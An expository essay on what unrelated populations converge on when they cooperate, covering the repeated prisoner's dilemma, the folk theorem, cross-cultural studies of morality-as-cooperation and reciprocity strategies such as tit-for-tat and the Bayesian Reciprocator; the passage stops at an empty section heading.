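# What converges when agents learn to cooperate: cooperation itself, its enforcement, efficient outcomes or particular norms

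## The question and the game theory behind it

In game theory, cooperation is a choice that requires giving something up, benefits someone else, and leaves everyone better off when everyone makes it. The theory explains how agents who care only about themselves can keep cooperating if they expect to meet again. It also shows that repeated meetings can support a huge variety of arrangements, including generous ones, exploitative ones, and ones with no cooperation at all. So when two unrelated populations both end up cooperating, it is not obvious what they have converged on.

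Two hypothetical fishing villages have never had any contact. In one, each family fishes its own stretch of the bay, and the neighbours cut the nets of anyone who strays. In the other, families fish where they like but stay ashore during the spawning months, and nobody trades with a family that goes out early. The fish last in both places. An observer might conclude that the villages share only the fact that they cooperate. She might instead think they share a way of enforcing cooperation, since both punish families that take too much. They might also share an outcome that wastes nothing, or a specific rule beneath the visible differences, such as that nobody may take what others have left to grow. These answers differ in how much they would let her predict about a third village or a nonhuman society.

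### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

The simplest model of the villagers' problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, are usually credited with discovering it. Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does. In a fishing version, Ana and Ben each choose whether to hold back (cooperate) or overfish (defect). The table shows what each earns in a season, with Ana's payoff first.

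| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben holds back, Ana earns 5 by overfishing and 3 by holding back. If Ben overfishes, she earns 1 by overfishing and 0 by holding back. Overfishing is better for her either way, and the same is true for Ben. Mutual defection, where both overfish, is therefore the game's only equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Yet if both held back, each would earn 3 instead of 1. If they took turns exploiting each other, each would average 2.5, which is still less than 3.

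If Ana and Ben play the same game every season and remember what happened before, they are playing a repeated game, and the single-season game is its stage game. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, expresses how much a player values a payoff next season relative to the same payoff this season. At δ = 0.9, a payoff next season is worth 0.9 of the same payoff today, and a payoff two seasons away is worth 0.81 of it. It makes little mathematical difference whether δ stands for impatience or for the probability that the game will continue for another season. Game theorists multiply the discounted sum of payoffs by (1 − δ) to keep it on the scale of one season, so a player who earns 3 every season has an average payoff of exactly 3.

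Suppose that Ana and Ben both adopt a policy of permanent retaliation: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect in every round from then on. If Ana keeps to it, she earns 3 each season, a discounted total of 3/(1 − δ). If she overfishes now, she earns 5 this season and 1 in every later one, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to the policy is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

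Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is what a defector gains in the round when she defects, and the denominator is the difference between her payoff in that round and her payoff in each round of retaliation. If δ is the probability of meeting again, a δ of one half means that the players expect two rounds in total, including the present one. At least with these payoffs, selfish agents don't need to expect a long future together in order to cooperate.

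Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the colleagues did not defect in every round. Commenting on a draft of Flood's report, John Nash described permanent retaliation and noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

No threat is harsher than permanent retaliation, so the threshold cannot be lowered. Ana can always overfish, which earns her at least 1 whatever Ben chooses. This is her minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. Permanent retaliation already holds a defector to this payoff. Below δ = 1/2, therefore, no pair of strategies can keep both players cooperating in every round.

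Partial cooperation can still survive there. Suppose Ana overfishes while Ben holds back this season, they swap roles the next, and any break in the pattern leads to permanent mutual defection. The player whose turn it is to hold back gives up 1 now to get 5 next season, which is enough to sustain the pattern for any δ of at least 1/4. Players too impatient for steady restraint could therefore still take turns. Together they would earn 5 a season instead of 6, and the loss would fall entirely on the player who holds back first. With δ between 1/4 and 1/2, the player who overfishes first has a discounted average payoff of more than 3, because the good season comes before the bad one.

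### The folk theorem

Permanent retaliation can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. There are several versions, which Rasmusen (1992) traces to different ways of making precise the loose idea that an infinitely repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes. Theorists must define "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium", and choose how to add up an endless stream of payoffs.

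*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) contains an early published version of the result. It shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than a given stage-game equilibrium does, by threatening to return to that equilibrium permanently if anyone deviates. In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes all feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minmax payoff, because the equilibrium and minmax payoffs are both 1. In many other games, the minmax payoff is lower than the equilibrium payoff. Rival firms, for example, may be able to hurt a deviator far more than ordinary competition would, so the threat of returning to ordinary competition cannot sustain some outcomes that a harsher threat could.

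Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, closed that gap. Call a list of payoffs, one per player, feasible if it is a weighted average of payoffs that the stage game can produce. For two players their theorem then runs as follows:

> For every feasible payoff pair (v₁, v₂) that gives each player strictly more than the minmax payoff, there is a threshold below 1 such that, whenever δ exceeds it, the infinitely repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the players' average payoffs are v₁ and v₂.

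The threshold of patience depends on the payoffs in question, so no single degree of patience need be enough for all of them. "Subgame-perfect" means that the strategies remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that should never occur. This rules out empty threats. Ben's threat to ruin himself to punish Ana may deter her in theory, but if she ignored it, he would have no reason to carry it out.

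The hard part of the proof is making punishment credible, because punishers need a reason to punish. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that, with discounting, it can fail to work to threaten those who don't punish, then those who don't punish them, and so on. If punishing hurts the punisher more than the victim, each layer of threats has to be more severe than the one before, and extending a punishment far into the future adds very little severity when players discount the future. In their solution for two players, any deviation leads each player to hold the other to the minmax payoff for a set number of rounds, after which both return to the original plan. Anyone who deviates during the punishment restarts it.

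With the payoffs in the table, even a short punishment can deter defection. If Ana defects once, she gains 2. Suppose both players then defect for two rounds before going back to cooperation. Ana loses 2 in each of those rounds, a loss worth 2δ + 2δ² to her today. The threat deters her when δ + δ² ≥ 1, that is, when δ is at least about 0.62. Slightly more patient players can therefore use two rounds of mutual defection instead of endless punishment.

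With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition that Fudenberg and Maskin call full dimensionality. Roughly, this means the players' payoffs must be able to vary independently. Their counterexample is a three-player game in which everyone always receives the same payoff. The other players could hold any one player down to 0, but they would suffer equally and could not be rewarded separately for carrying out the punishment. In that game, no subgame-perfect equilibrium has an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are. Where payoffs can vary independently, the punishers can be rewarded with a small bonus after the punishment ends, and the theorem holds.

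The length of the game also matters. If Ana and Ben know that they will play a hundred seasons, both will overfish in the last one, since nothing comes after it. Nothing they do in the ninety-ninth can change that, so they will overfish then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season. By this reasoning, called backward induction, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is to defect in every season. But in long games of known length, people play much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. One explanation is that each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is not strictly rational, which gives both a reason to protect a reputation for returning favours.

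This explanation does not narrow down the possible outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin found that they could approximate any payoffs above the minmax point in a long but finite game by changing the *kind* of irrationality that players suspect in one another, however small its probability. A theorist who wants to predict a particular outcome therefore has to justify assuming a particular kind of irrationality.

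The basic folk theorem assumes that players observe one another's past actions. Fishers, however, may see only the size of the remaining stock, which depends on luck as well as restraint. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994) proved in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* that the theorem still holds in such cases if the public evidence is good enough to tell culprits apart. Their central condition is that the players have some ways of playing under which no deviation by one player produces the same distribution of public outcomes as a deviation by another.

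The basic folk theorem also ignores the possibility that players will agree to cancel a punishment. If two seasons of mutual overfishing hurt Ben as much as Ana, both have good reason to call them off, and a defector who foresees this has less to fear. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, found that in many games this possibility strictly limits the cooperative outcomes that players can sustain. Of all these qualifications, this one bears most directly on convergence, because it rules out some outcomes however patient the players are, though it does not by itself single one out.

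### How much the theorem permits

A graph can show the permitted outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma, with Ana's average payoff on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical. The four cells of the table are the points (1, 1) for mutual defection, (5, 0) and (0, 5) for one-sided exploitation, and (3, 3) for mutual cooperation. The players can reach any point on or inside the quadrilateral with these corners by mixing the four outcomes in different proportions over time. The quadrilateral has an area of 10.

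Neither player would accept less than 1, and removing the points that give either player less leaves a smaller quadrilateral with corners at (1, 1), (4.33, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4.33). Its area is 20/3, or about 6.67. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any payoffs in its interior. About two thirds of the feasible area in this game is therefore sustainable as the players' patience approaches its limit.

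Permanent defection, at (1, 1), is in the region but on its edge, where the theorem as stated does not apply. It is still an equilibrium at any value of δ, because if Ben will always overfish, Ana's best reply is to always overfish too. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible, but permanent defection remains just as stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for any fraction from 0 to 1, there is an equilibrium in which both players cooperate in exactly that fraction of the rounds.

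The region also contains very lopsided bargains, such as the point (4.2, 1.2) near its right-hand corner. Ana and Ben reach it if both hold back in two fifths of the seasons, while in the other three fifths Ana overfishes and Ben holds back. Ben accepts an average of 1.2 a season because he would get only 1 under permanent defection. He has only 0.2 a season to lose, so he must be patient for the bargain to last. If a public lottery decides before each season which pattern applies, and both players threaten permanent defection, the bargain holds once δ reaches 10/11, or about 0.91. In the theory it is an equilibrium like any other, sustained by the same threat as the equal bargain, though an outsider might call it exploitation.

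The two thirds measures a set of payoffs, not a probability, and the theorem doesn't show how often real players end up in each part of the set. The figure also understates the variety, because many different strategies can produce the same payoffs. Permanent retaliation and the two-season version both yield (3, 3), and an observer could not tell them apart as long as nobody defects.

### Four levels and three kinds of convergence

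Patience and repetition rule out few outcomes, so they cannot by themselves explain why unrelated populations would converge. If such populations do converge, something else must select the outcome, whether evolution, learning, bargaining or features of the environment that they happen to share. How far any of these narrows the possible outcomes depends on the level of convergence, meaning how abstractly one must describe different populations before they count as having arrived at the same thing. The four main candidates for what converges are cooperation itself, its enforcement, efficient outcomes and particular norms.

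The most abstract level is **cooperation itself**. Two populations have converged at this level if both have reached an equilibrium in the cooperative equilibrium set. This set contains every equilibrium in which the players of a repeated game sustain cooperation, however they divide its gains. The two fishing villages qualify. The set excludes permanent defection, but it includes Ana and Ben's equilibria at (3, 3), at (4.2, 1.2), and at (2, 2), where they both hold back half the time and both overfish the other half.

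A more specific claim is that agents converge on **enforcement logic**, the conditional responses, such as reciprocity, exclusion and punishment, that make deviation unprofitable. Cutting nets and refusing to trade are different acts, but they share the same logic if each responds to what the offender did and makes the offender lose more than the offence gained. Agents could converge on this logic and still reach different outcomes. At δ = 0.95, the threat of permanent defection sustains all three of the bargains just listed, including the wasteful and lopsided ones.

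An outcome is **efficient** if no player could do better without another doing worse. Both (3, 3) and (4.2, 1.2) are efficient, but (2, 2) is not, since each player could have 3 instead. A population can punish every offence and still be enforcing a rule that leads to an inefficient outcome.

**Particular norms** are the most concrete candidate. A norm is a specific rule of conduct that a population follows and expects, such as which side to drive on or who owns a catch. The two villages' norms differ on the surface, since one divides the water and the other divides the year. Some writers, including Andrew Critch, still expect a few norms to recur very widely. His *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* is about which moral verdicts agents from successful civilizations would settle on without any shared history.

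At every level, "convergence" can also mean three different things: that different minds represent the same thing (convergence of concepts), that they act alike (convergence of behaviour), or that they want the same thing (convergence of motivation). People easily confuse the three, but the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows that one does not imply another. Ana and Ben may cooperate for decades, just as two devoted friends would, while neither cares about the other. The difference in motives would appear as soon as one of them learned that this season was the last. Shared concepts do not guarantee shared behaviour or motives either. A fisher with a δ of 0.1 can understand the whole theory of retaliation, predict exactly what her neighbours will do, and overfish anyway because the future means so little to her. The gap between concepts and motives matters a good deal when the other party is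 an advanced AI system.

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is the claim that most physical systems have compact summaries containing nearly everything relevant at a distance, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same summaries. It may apply to some descriptions of cooperation and not others, because one description may have such a summary while another depends on accidents of local history, as the boundary between two families' waters does. A commenter on Wentworth's post made a similar distinction about justice, saying that there may be natural game-theoretic abstractions related to it, but that human concepts of justice probably also depend on social instincts with a long and chaotic evolutionary past. *Natural Latents* (2025), a later work by Wentworth and David Lorell, formalizes the idea using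 the natural latent, a variable that one can recover from each of several observations alone and that explains all the dependence between them. Both versions are claims about which concepts minds will share, and don't address whether minds that share a concept of cooperation will cooperate or want to.

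## The view that only sustained cooperation converges

The main reason to think that unrelated populations have only cooperation itself in common is that many devices can sustain it. The first fishing village could replace net-cutting with fines, and the second could replace its closed season with a limit on boats, and both would still have fish. The problems of living together recur everywhere, but which solution a population adopts depends on its history. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) compares cooperative strategies to eating utensils, which come in many kinds but do the same job. This view is consistent with the folk theorem, which permits a huge range of arrangements.

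### Morality as cooperation

The most developed version of the view is morality-as-cooperation, which holds that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) use evolutionary biology and game theory to distinguish seven types of cooperation. People help their relatives, because genes for doing so can spread through the relatives who share them. They help their group, because many projects succeed only if people coordinate. They return favours, which protects cooperation from free riders. In the other four types, people settle conflicts without a destructive fight by displaying strength and courage, deferring to superiors, dividing what is in dispute, or respecting prior possession.

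Only returning favours corresponds to the game that Ana and Ben play. In a pure coordination problem, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, nobody gains by deviating once the others have settled on an answer. "Cooperation" therefore covers more here than giving something up for a shared benefit, and evidence for the theory is not automatically evidence about prisoner's dilemmas.

The theory predicts that people everywhere will consider all seven behaviours morally good. To test this, Curry and colleagues searched the standard sample of 60 societies in the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. The sample is drawn at random within each of six world regions. It includes only societies on which the archive has at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and where a professional ethnographer who knew the language lived for more than a year. The search produced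 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read them all and recorded whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, independently coded the 1,426 paragraphs they judged relevant, and the three then resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

This left 962 observations of moral approval or disapproval, of which 961 were approving. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one ethnographer, admire open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as valuing respect for property. The average society showed 4.4 of the seven values, and no value was significantly more common in some regions than in others.

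The score of 961 out of 962 is weaker evidence than it looks. Under the coding rules, any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, and words like "loyalty" already imply approval. Before discussion, the coders' agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.58 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For fairness it was 0.14, because the third coder had included sharing in general. The final count found fairness in only nine of the 60 societies. Curry and colleagues reply that the ethnographers were not looking for these values and probably left many unrecorded, and societies with more paragraphs did tend to show more of the values. That is plausible, but it means the other 51 societies provide no evidence either way about fairness.

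Alfano and colleagues later extended the search to 256 societies, the original 60 and 196 others, by having a computer count words. They listed virtue and vice words for each value, starting with experts' suggestions and adding words from a lexical database. The reciprocity list includes "iou" and "give-and-take". They then calculated what share of the words in each of 9,653 paragraphs on ethics came from each list. The shares varied only slightly between regions and ways of making a living. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each value. The computer count's category for bravery also includes generosity.

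| Value | Coded by hand, 60 societies | Coded by machine, same 60 | Coded by machine, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Helping the group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Deference | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Respect for property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

The machine mostly overestimates. People had already coded 138 of 2,436 paragraphs as being about helping kin, while the machine picked out 579, of which only 110 were right. Its agreement with the hand coding ranged from a kappa of 0.08 to 0.25. Alfano and colleagues reason that, since the word counts are similar in both groups of societies, the machine probably overestimates by about as much in both, so the true frequencies should be similar too. This inference is reasonable but indirect. A word count also cannot distinguish a paragraph that praises helping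 one's family from one that condemns it, so the larger study adds nothing to the earlier finding that people almost always approve.

Alfano and colleagues did read some of the paragraphs, and a few seem to contradict the theory. Bedouin, Greek shepherds and Pashtun admire certain kinds of theft. One ethnographer reported that the Navajo insist on repaying every debt, while another reported that they regard help as free. The !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, and their heroes are healers. Alfano and colleagues suggest that in such cases one value competes with another. This explanation works for theft, where people admire the thief's daring. It is less convincing for the !Kung, because the ethnographer reports that they have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity for another value to outweigh.

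Exceptions like these count against the claim that all seven values are universal. They count less against the view that only cooperation converges, because if that view were true, we would expect the details to vary. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family above group while others did the reverse, and that a duty of revenge was overwhelming in some places but gave way to group solidarity in others. Nearly every society recognized property, but societies differed over who could own what, including whether people could own one another.

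### Moral concepts as a guide to cooperation

These studies record what people praise but don't explain why people in different places would come to think in similar terms. In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, Sterelny and Fraser (2017) argue that some ways of living together make cooperation profitable and stable while others erode it, whatever anyone believes about them. People who recognized the difference did better. They were more likely to be chosen as partners, since others prefer partners with a good reputation, and the surest way to get a good reputation is usually to deserve it. Once social life became too complex to negotiate case by case, people also gained by learning the default patterns that others expected them to follow. Sterelny and Fraser conclude that moral thinking evolved partly to track facts about cooperation.

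Sterelny and Fraser compare moral traditions to ancient astronomy. Ancient stargazers were wrong about nearly all the general principles, and counted the sun and moon as planets. They could still navigate and keep a calendar because their practices were sensitive to how the lights in the sky actually moved. Moral traditions might likewise contain a good deal of false theory and still reliably help people overcome the obstacles to working together.

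If this is right, it supports convergence of concepts, because any population under pressure to cooperate would have reason to represent the facts that make cooperation succeed or fail. Philosophers may dispute whether these are moral facts or only useful information for people who already want to cooperate, but for convergence it is enough that the facts exist and that agents can learn them.

The account predicts much less agreement about rules. Sterelny and Fraser doubt that there is a single best set of norms, because what works depends on a group's size, diversity and way of life, and because a larger total gain may come with a worse distribution. They do expect true moral maxims to belong to near-optimal sets of norms, which is a claim about efficiency as well as cooperation. They also stress that tracking is only one function of moral thinking. Some norms merely coordinate people, as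 linguistic conventions do, and others may mark who belongs to the group. There is no reason to expect selection to make these norms agree between groups.

The argument also doesn't establish that motivations converge. Sterelny and Fraser hold that moral claims motivate people because of deep but contingent features of typical human personalities, not because of the claims' content. Those features evolved because being moral was usually in people's interests. A mind without them could know the same facts and not be motivated by them.

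### Actual cooperation and possible cooperation

The claim that surviving societies cooperate is easy to confuse with the claim that they share a set of possible equilibria.

Suppose two pairs of fishers have the payoffs of Ana and Ben and a discount factor of 0.95. One pair holds back every season and the other overfishes every season. Only the first pair cooperates, but both have the same cooperative equilibrium set, because the set depends on the payoffs, the players' patience and what they can observe, not on what they do. A third pair, with a discount factor of 0.3, takes turns overfishing. This pair cooperates in a limited sense, but its set is smaller because players that impatient cannot sustain restraint by both in every season. Sharing a cooperative equilibrium set is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for populations to all cooperate.

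The claim about the set concerns what could have happened. Two populations in the same situation share the set, just as two chess matches share the same legal games, whether or not either population has learned or evolved anything. An observer who visits one village sees only one member of the set. To learn the rest, she would have to calculate them from the payoffs, compare many villages in similar circumstances, or change the circumstances and see what the villagers did. Ethnographies of 60 societies do not settle the matter, because the societies differ in size, livelihood and much else. They therefore probably have different sets, and the ethnographies provide at most one example from each.

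The strongest form of the view holds that similar situations make similar ranges of cooperative arrangements possible, and that history determines which one arises in each place. But it also needs an explanation of why populations reach any of these arrangements at all.

### Permanent defection is also an equilibrium

Repetition does not rule out permanent defection, but selection might. Suppose that in a large population everyone always defects, and a few newcomers adopt permanent retaliation. Let δ be 0.9. Two newcomers who meet earn an average of 3. A newcomer who meets a defector earns 0 in the first season and 1 afterwards, an average of 0.9. The defectors, who almost always meet one another, earn 1. If a fraction p of a newcomer's partners are also newcomers, the newcomers do better when

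3p + 0.9(1 − p) > 1,

that is, when p is more than 1/21, or about 5 percent. They need only meet one another slightly more often than that for their way of life to spread, provided that people copy what pays. A few defectors cannot reverse the process in the same way. Against a retaliator a defector earns an average of 1.4 and against another defector 1, while the retaliators around them earn 3.

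The partner choice that Sterelny and Fraser describe would help the newcomers find each other. So permanent defection is stable against a lone cooperator, but not against a small cluster of cooperators if the players are patient enough. This is a good reply to the objection, though it relies on assumptions about how people learn and meet that are not part of the folk theorem.

The argument also fits the view that cooperation converges while its form does not. Newcomers might hold back only every other season, starting with the first, and retaliate permanently against anyone who breaks the pattern. Together they would average about 2.05, so they too could spread among defectors if about 9 percent of their meetings were with each other. Selection against permanent defection can therefore favour a wasteful arrangement as well as an efficient one.

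### Societies that did not last

Ethnographers can do fieldwork only in societies that still exist. If groups that fail to cooperate break up, starve or join their neighbours, they will be missing from any archive, and cooperation will look universal. If 1,000 groups formed, 100 of them managed to cooperate, and only those 100 lasted long enough to be described, every description would be of a cooperative society, even though 900 groups had failed.

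A defender can accept all this, since differential survival is one way for populations to converge. But the evidence then supports only the claim that societies which last are cooperative, which is weaker than the claim that societies tend to become cooperative. The weaker claim gives little reason to expect cooperation in a new population that selection has not yet tested. A study that followed groups from their founding, including those that broke up, could help to separate the two claims.

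The surviving societies are not independent of one another either. They trade, conquer and copy, so two similar moral codes may have a single origin. Curry and colleagues chose their sample partly to reduce this problem, but acknowledge that it remains. The records are also incomplete. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in moralizing gods across 15 cultures, lists systematically missing data and unrepresentative samples among the biases of research based on coded ethnographies. Curry and colleagues suggest that missing material may have led them to underestimate how common the seven values are, but it could also hide societies that were indifferent to some of them.

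### The objection from coarse description

Almost any two things are alike if they are described loosely enough. This problem arises when biologists and philosophers argue about whether evolution repeats itself. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould held that if the history of life started again from an early point, it would turn out very differently. Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, pointed to unrelated lineages that arrived at similar solutions, such as the camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates. Whether such cases refute Gould depends partly on how the trait is described. Octopuses and humans both have eyes with a lens and a retina, but the nerve fibres run behind the light-sensitive cells in octopuses and in front of them in humans. A description as loose as "responds to light" would mean that plants have converged on the same trait.

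"Cooperation" may be as loose a category as "responds to light". Curry and colleagues concede that they would have found lower frequencies if they had divided property more narrowly, by who could own what. Their categories also cover opposites. Bravery and deference both count as cooperative, and under reciprocity the coders looked for both revenge and forgiveness. Only a very unusual society would praise none of these. In a comment published with the study, the philosopher David Wong suggested that the concept may be too broad and indeterminate to show which forms of cooperation suit which conditions.

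In another comment, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would falsify the theory. Curry and colleagues answered that they had looked for societies that condemn the seven behaviours and found none, and they agreed that a part of morality unrelated to cooperation would count against the theory. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban had cited a possible example, the Indian prohibition on killing cows, which they said has nothing to do with cooperation and has caused great suffering. Curry and colleagues replied that people may regard cows as family, symbols of group identity, creatures to whom they owe gratitude, or signs of wealth and status. Any of these might be true, but offering four possible explanations for a taboo does not amount to predicting it.

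A coarse description can still be informative, but it has to exclude something that could easily have happened. People who do not know the expected answer should be able to apply it consistently, and it should predict facts beyond those used to apply it. For example, an animal with a camera eye needs some way of focusing, so a biologist can look for one before dissecting the eye.

The philosopher Russell Powell has argued that some similar traits are weaker evidence against Gould than others, because they evolved from developmental machinery that the lineages inherited from a common ancestor. Human societies share an ancestor and nearly all of their psychology, so the 256 societies are not independent experiments, and agreement among them is weak evidence about minds that evolved separately or did not evolve at all.

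By these standards, the finding that societies approve of cooperation is weak. A more demanding test would be whether societies facing different problems of cooperation rank the seven values differently, as the theory predicts. For example, people who often deal with strangers might put more weight on fairness than people who deal mostly with kin. Neither cross-cultural study tested this prediction.

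Sustained cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is a more informative description, although it doesn't specify how the players divide the gains. It rules out permanent defection. An observer who knows only that selfish players have kept cooperating can also predict that someone would respond to a defection, even if she has never seen one. If Ana, for example, cares only about her own payoffs and still doesn't overfish, she must expect to lose at least as much later by overfishing as she would gain now.

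## The view that reciprocity and punishment converge

Selfish players can keep cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma only if someone would make a defector lose at least as much as she gains by defecting. The claim that enforcement converges therefore has stronger initial support than the claim that cooperation itself does, because this requirement follows from the payoffs rather than from a sample of related societies.

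The argument applies only where someone gains by defecting. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, set aside cases in which an animal helps others as a side effect of helping itself, because such help needs no enforcement. Affection can also make threats unnecessary. If Ana valued each unit of Ben's catch at more than two thirds of a unit of her own, and expected him to hold back, she would hold back too, even in a single season.

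### What a conditional strategy has to do

Among selfish players, a strategy that sustains cooperation must detect defections and attribute them correctly, which means identifying the culprit and telling a deliberate offence from an accident or a justified reply to an earlier offence. It must then respond severely enough to make the offence unprofitable. Unless nobody ever makes a mistake, it must also resume cooperation afterwards, or one accident will end the relationship.

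Well-known strategies for the prisoner's dilemma do these jobs unequally well. The table compares four of them.

| Strategy | Rule | Two users, after one mistake | Against a permanent defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | Cooperate until someone defects, then always defect | Both defect from then on | Loses only in the first round |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the other's last move | They take turns defecting | Loses only in the first round |
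| Generous tit-for-tat | As tit-for-tat, but forgive some defections at random | Cooperation returns after a while | Loses whenever it forgives |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperate first; repeat the last move after earning 5 or 3, switch after 1 or 0 | Both defect once, then cooperate | Loses every other round |

Two tit-for-tat players who make very rare mistakes spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half taking turns defecting, and a quarter in mutual defection, because each new mistake moves them from one pattern to another. They average 2.25 a season instead of 3. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers quickly from mistakes, but with Ana and Ben's payoffs it is too lenient to deter deliberate defection. A player who defects on purpose gains 2 and then loses 2δ, which is always slightly less, in the one season of mutual defection that follows.

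Drawing on such observations, researchers at IST Austria and their collaborators proposed that a robust cooperative strategy should cooperate with itself, correct errors and retaliate sufficiently against defectors. These requirements define a family of many strategies.

### Tournaments and the robustness of retaliation

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this family famous. He asked game theorists to submit programs and had every program play every other for 200 rounds, as García and van Veelen (2018) recount in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*. Tit-for-tat won. Axelrod attributed its success to being nice (never defecting first), retaliating and forgiving, according to *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016).

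Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its partner in any match, because it never defects more often than the partner does. It won by getting good results for both players across many matches. But the winner of such a tournament depends on who enters, and Axelrod's entrants were programs that game theorists chose to submit. In a later simulation, he let strategies evolve. Each strategy could remember three rounds, which allowed 2⁷⁰ possible strategies, and populations of 20 evolved for 50 to 150 generations. Strategies resembling tit-for-tat became common, but cooperation sometimes collapsed and then recovered.

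Bendor and Swistak (1997), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, proved a more general result that does not depend on a particular list of entrants. It concerns how common a strategy must be before selection can no longer reduce its share. Strategies that cooperate conditionally and retaliate need the smallest share, less efficient strategies need a larger one, and pure defection needs the largest. The result covers many games besides the prisoner's dilemma.

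In the earlier example of newcomers among defectors, with δ at 0.9 and random meetings, permanent retaliators do better than permanent defectors once they make up about 6 percent of the population. Defectors can resist them only if they make up more than about 94 percent. Bendor and Swistak's theorem covers invasions by any strategy, so the shares it requires are at least as large as these, but retaliatory cooperation is still easier to reach and to keep than defection.

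### A reciprocator that infers motives

Tit-for-tat needs a game with two labelled moves, one for cooperation and one for defection. People rarely face the same choice twice, and they care why someone acted as well as what he did. In 2025 Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, presented a strategy for this more realistic setting, the Bayesian Reciprocator. For two players its rule is:

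> Ana's utility = Ana's payoff + (her belief that Ben follows this same rule) × Ben's payoff

Suppose Ana can pay 1 to give Ben 3. She does so if she puts the probability that Ben is a reciprocator above one third. In the model, that probability starts at one half, so she gives. After Ben acts, she updates it by Bayes' rule, comparing how likely his action would be if he were a reciprocator, a selfish player or an unconditional altruist. If mistakes occur 2.5 percent of the time and Ben keeps everything at his first opportunity, the probability falls to less than one twentieth, and she stops giving.

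Ana also has to consider what Ben believes about her to tell whether he is selfish. If she has just refused to help him, his refusal may be a justified reply from a reciprocator who now thinks she is selfish. Modelling his beliefs about her beliefs about his, and so on, would quickly become unmanageable. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by having the players keep track of what an observer would conclude from the events they have all seen. The Bayesian Reciprocator detects, attributes, responds and resumes without a separate rule for each. It never calculates whether a threat would deter anyone, and it forgives a trusted partner more readily than a stranger.

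Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested Bayesian Reciprocators in games that never repeated exactly. A program drew new costs, benefits and numbers of options each time, and each decision affected one or two other players. In populations of ten, selfish players did best when pairs met fewer than three times, and Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common type when pairs met three times or more. When pairs met nine times, Bayesian Reciprocators remained the most common until mistakes exceeded roughly 30 percent of actions. They also did well when nobody met the same partner twice, if enough others could watch. They were more vulnerable to errors of perception, because observers who think they saw the same event then form different beliefs. Selfish players won when the rate of perception errors was 7.5 percent or more.

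Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator against the established strategies in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. With only the established strategies, cooperation broke down once the error rate exceeded 10 percent, but adding the Bayesian Reciprocator sustained it at two to three times that rate. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, the most common cooperative strategy also depended on whether players moved simultaneously or in turn. When it was included, it was the most common strategy in both versions for nearly all the settings tested.

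This is good evidence that inferring motives widens the conditions for cooperation, but weaker evidence that unrelated minds would arrive at this particular design. The researchers designed the Bayesian Reciprocator and gave it a correct list of the types it might meet, though its success did not depend on the exact starting belief. The competition also included only a limited set of strategies. The rule gives weight only to agents who value others in the same way, so two populations of reciprocators with different rules for valuing others might fail to recognize each other as cooperators.

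### Enforcement in biology and across societies

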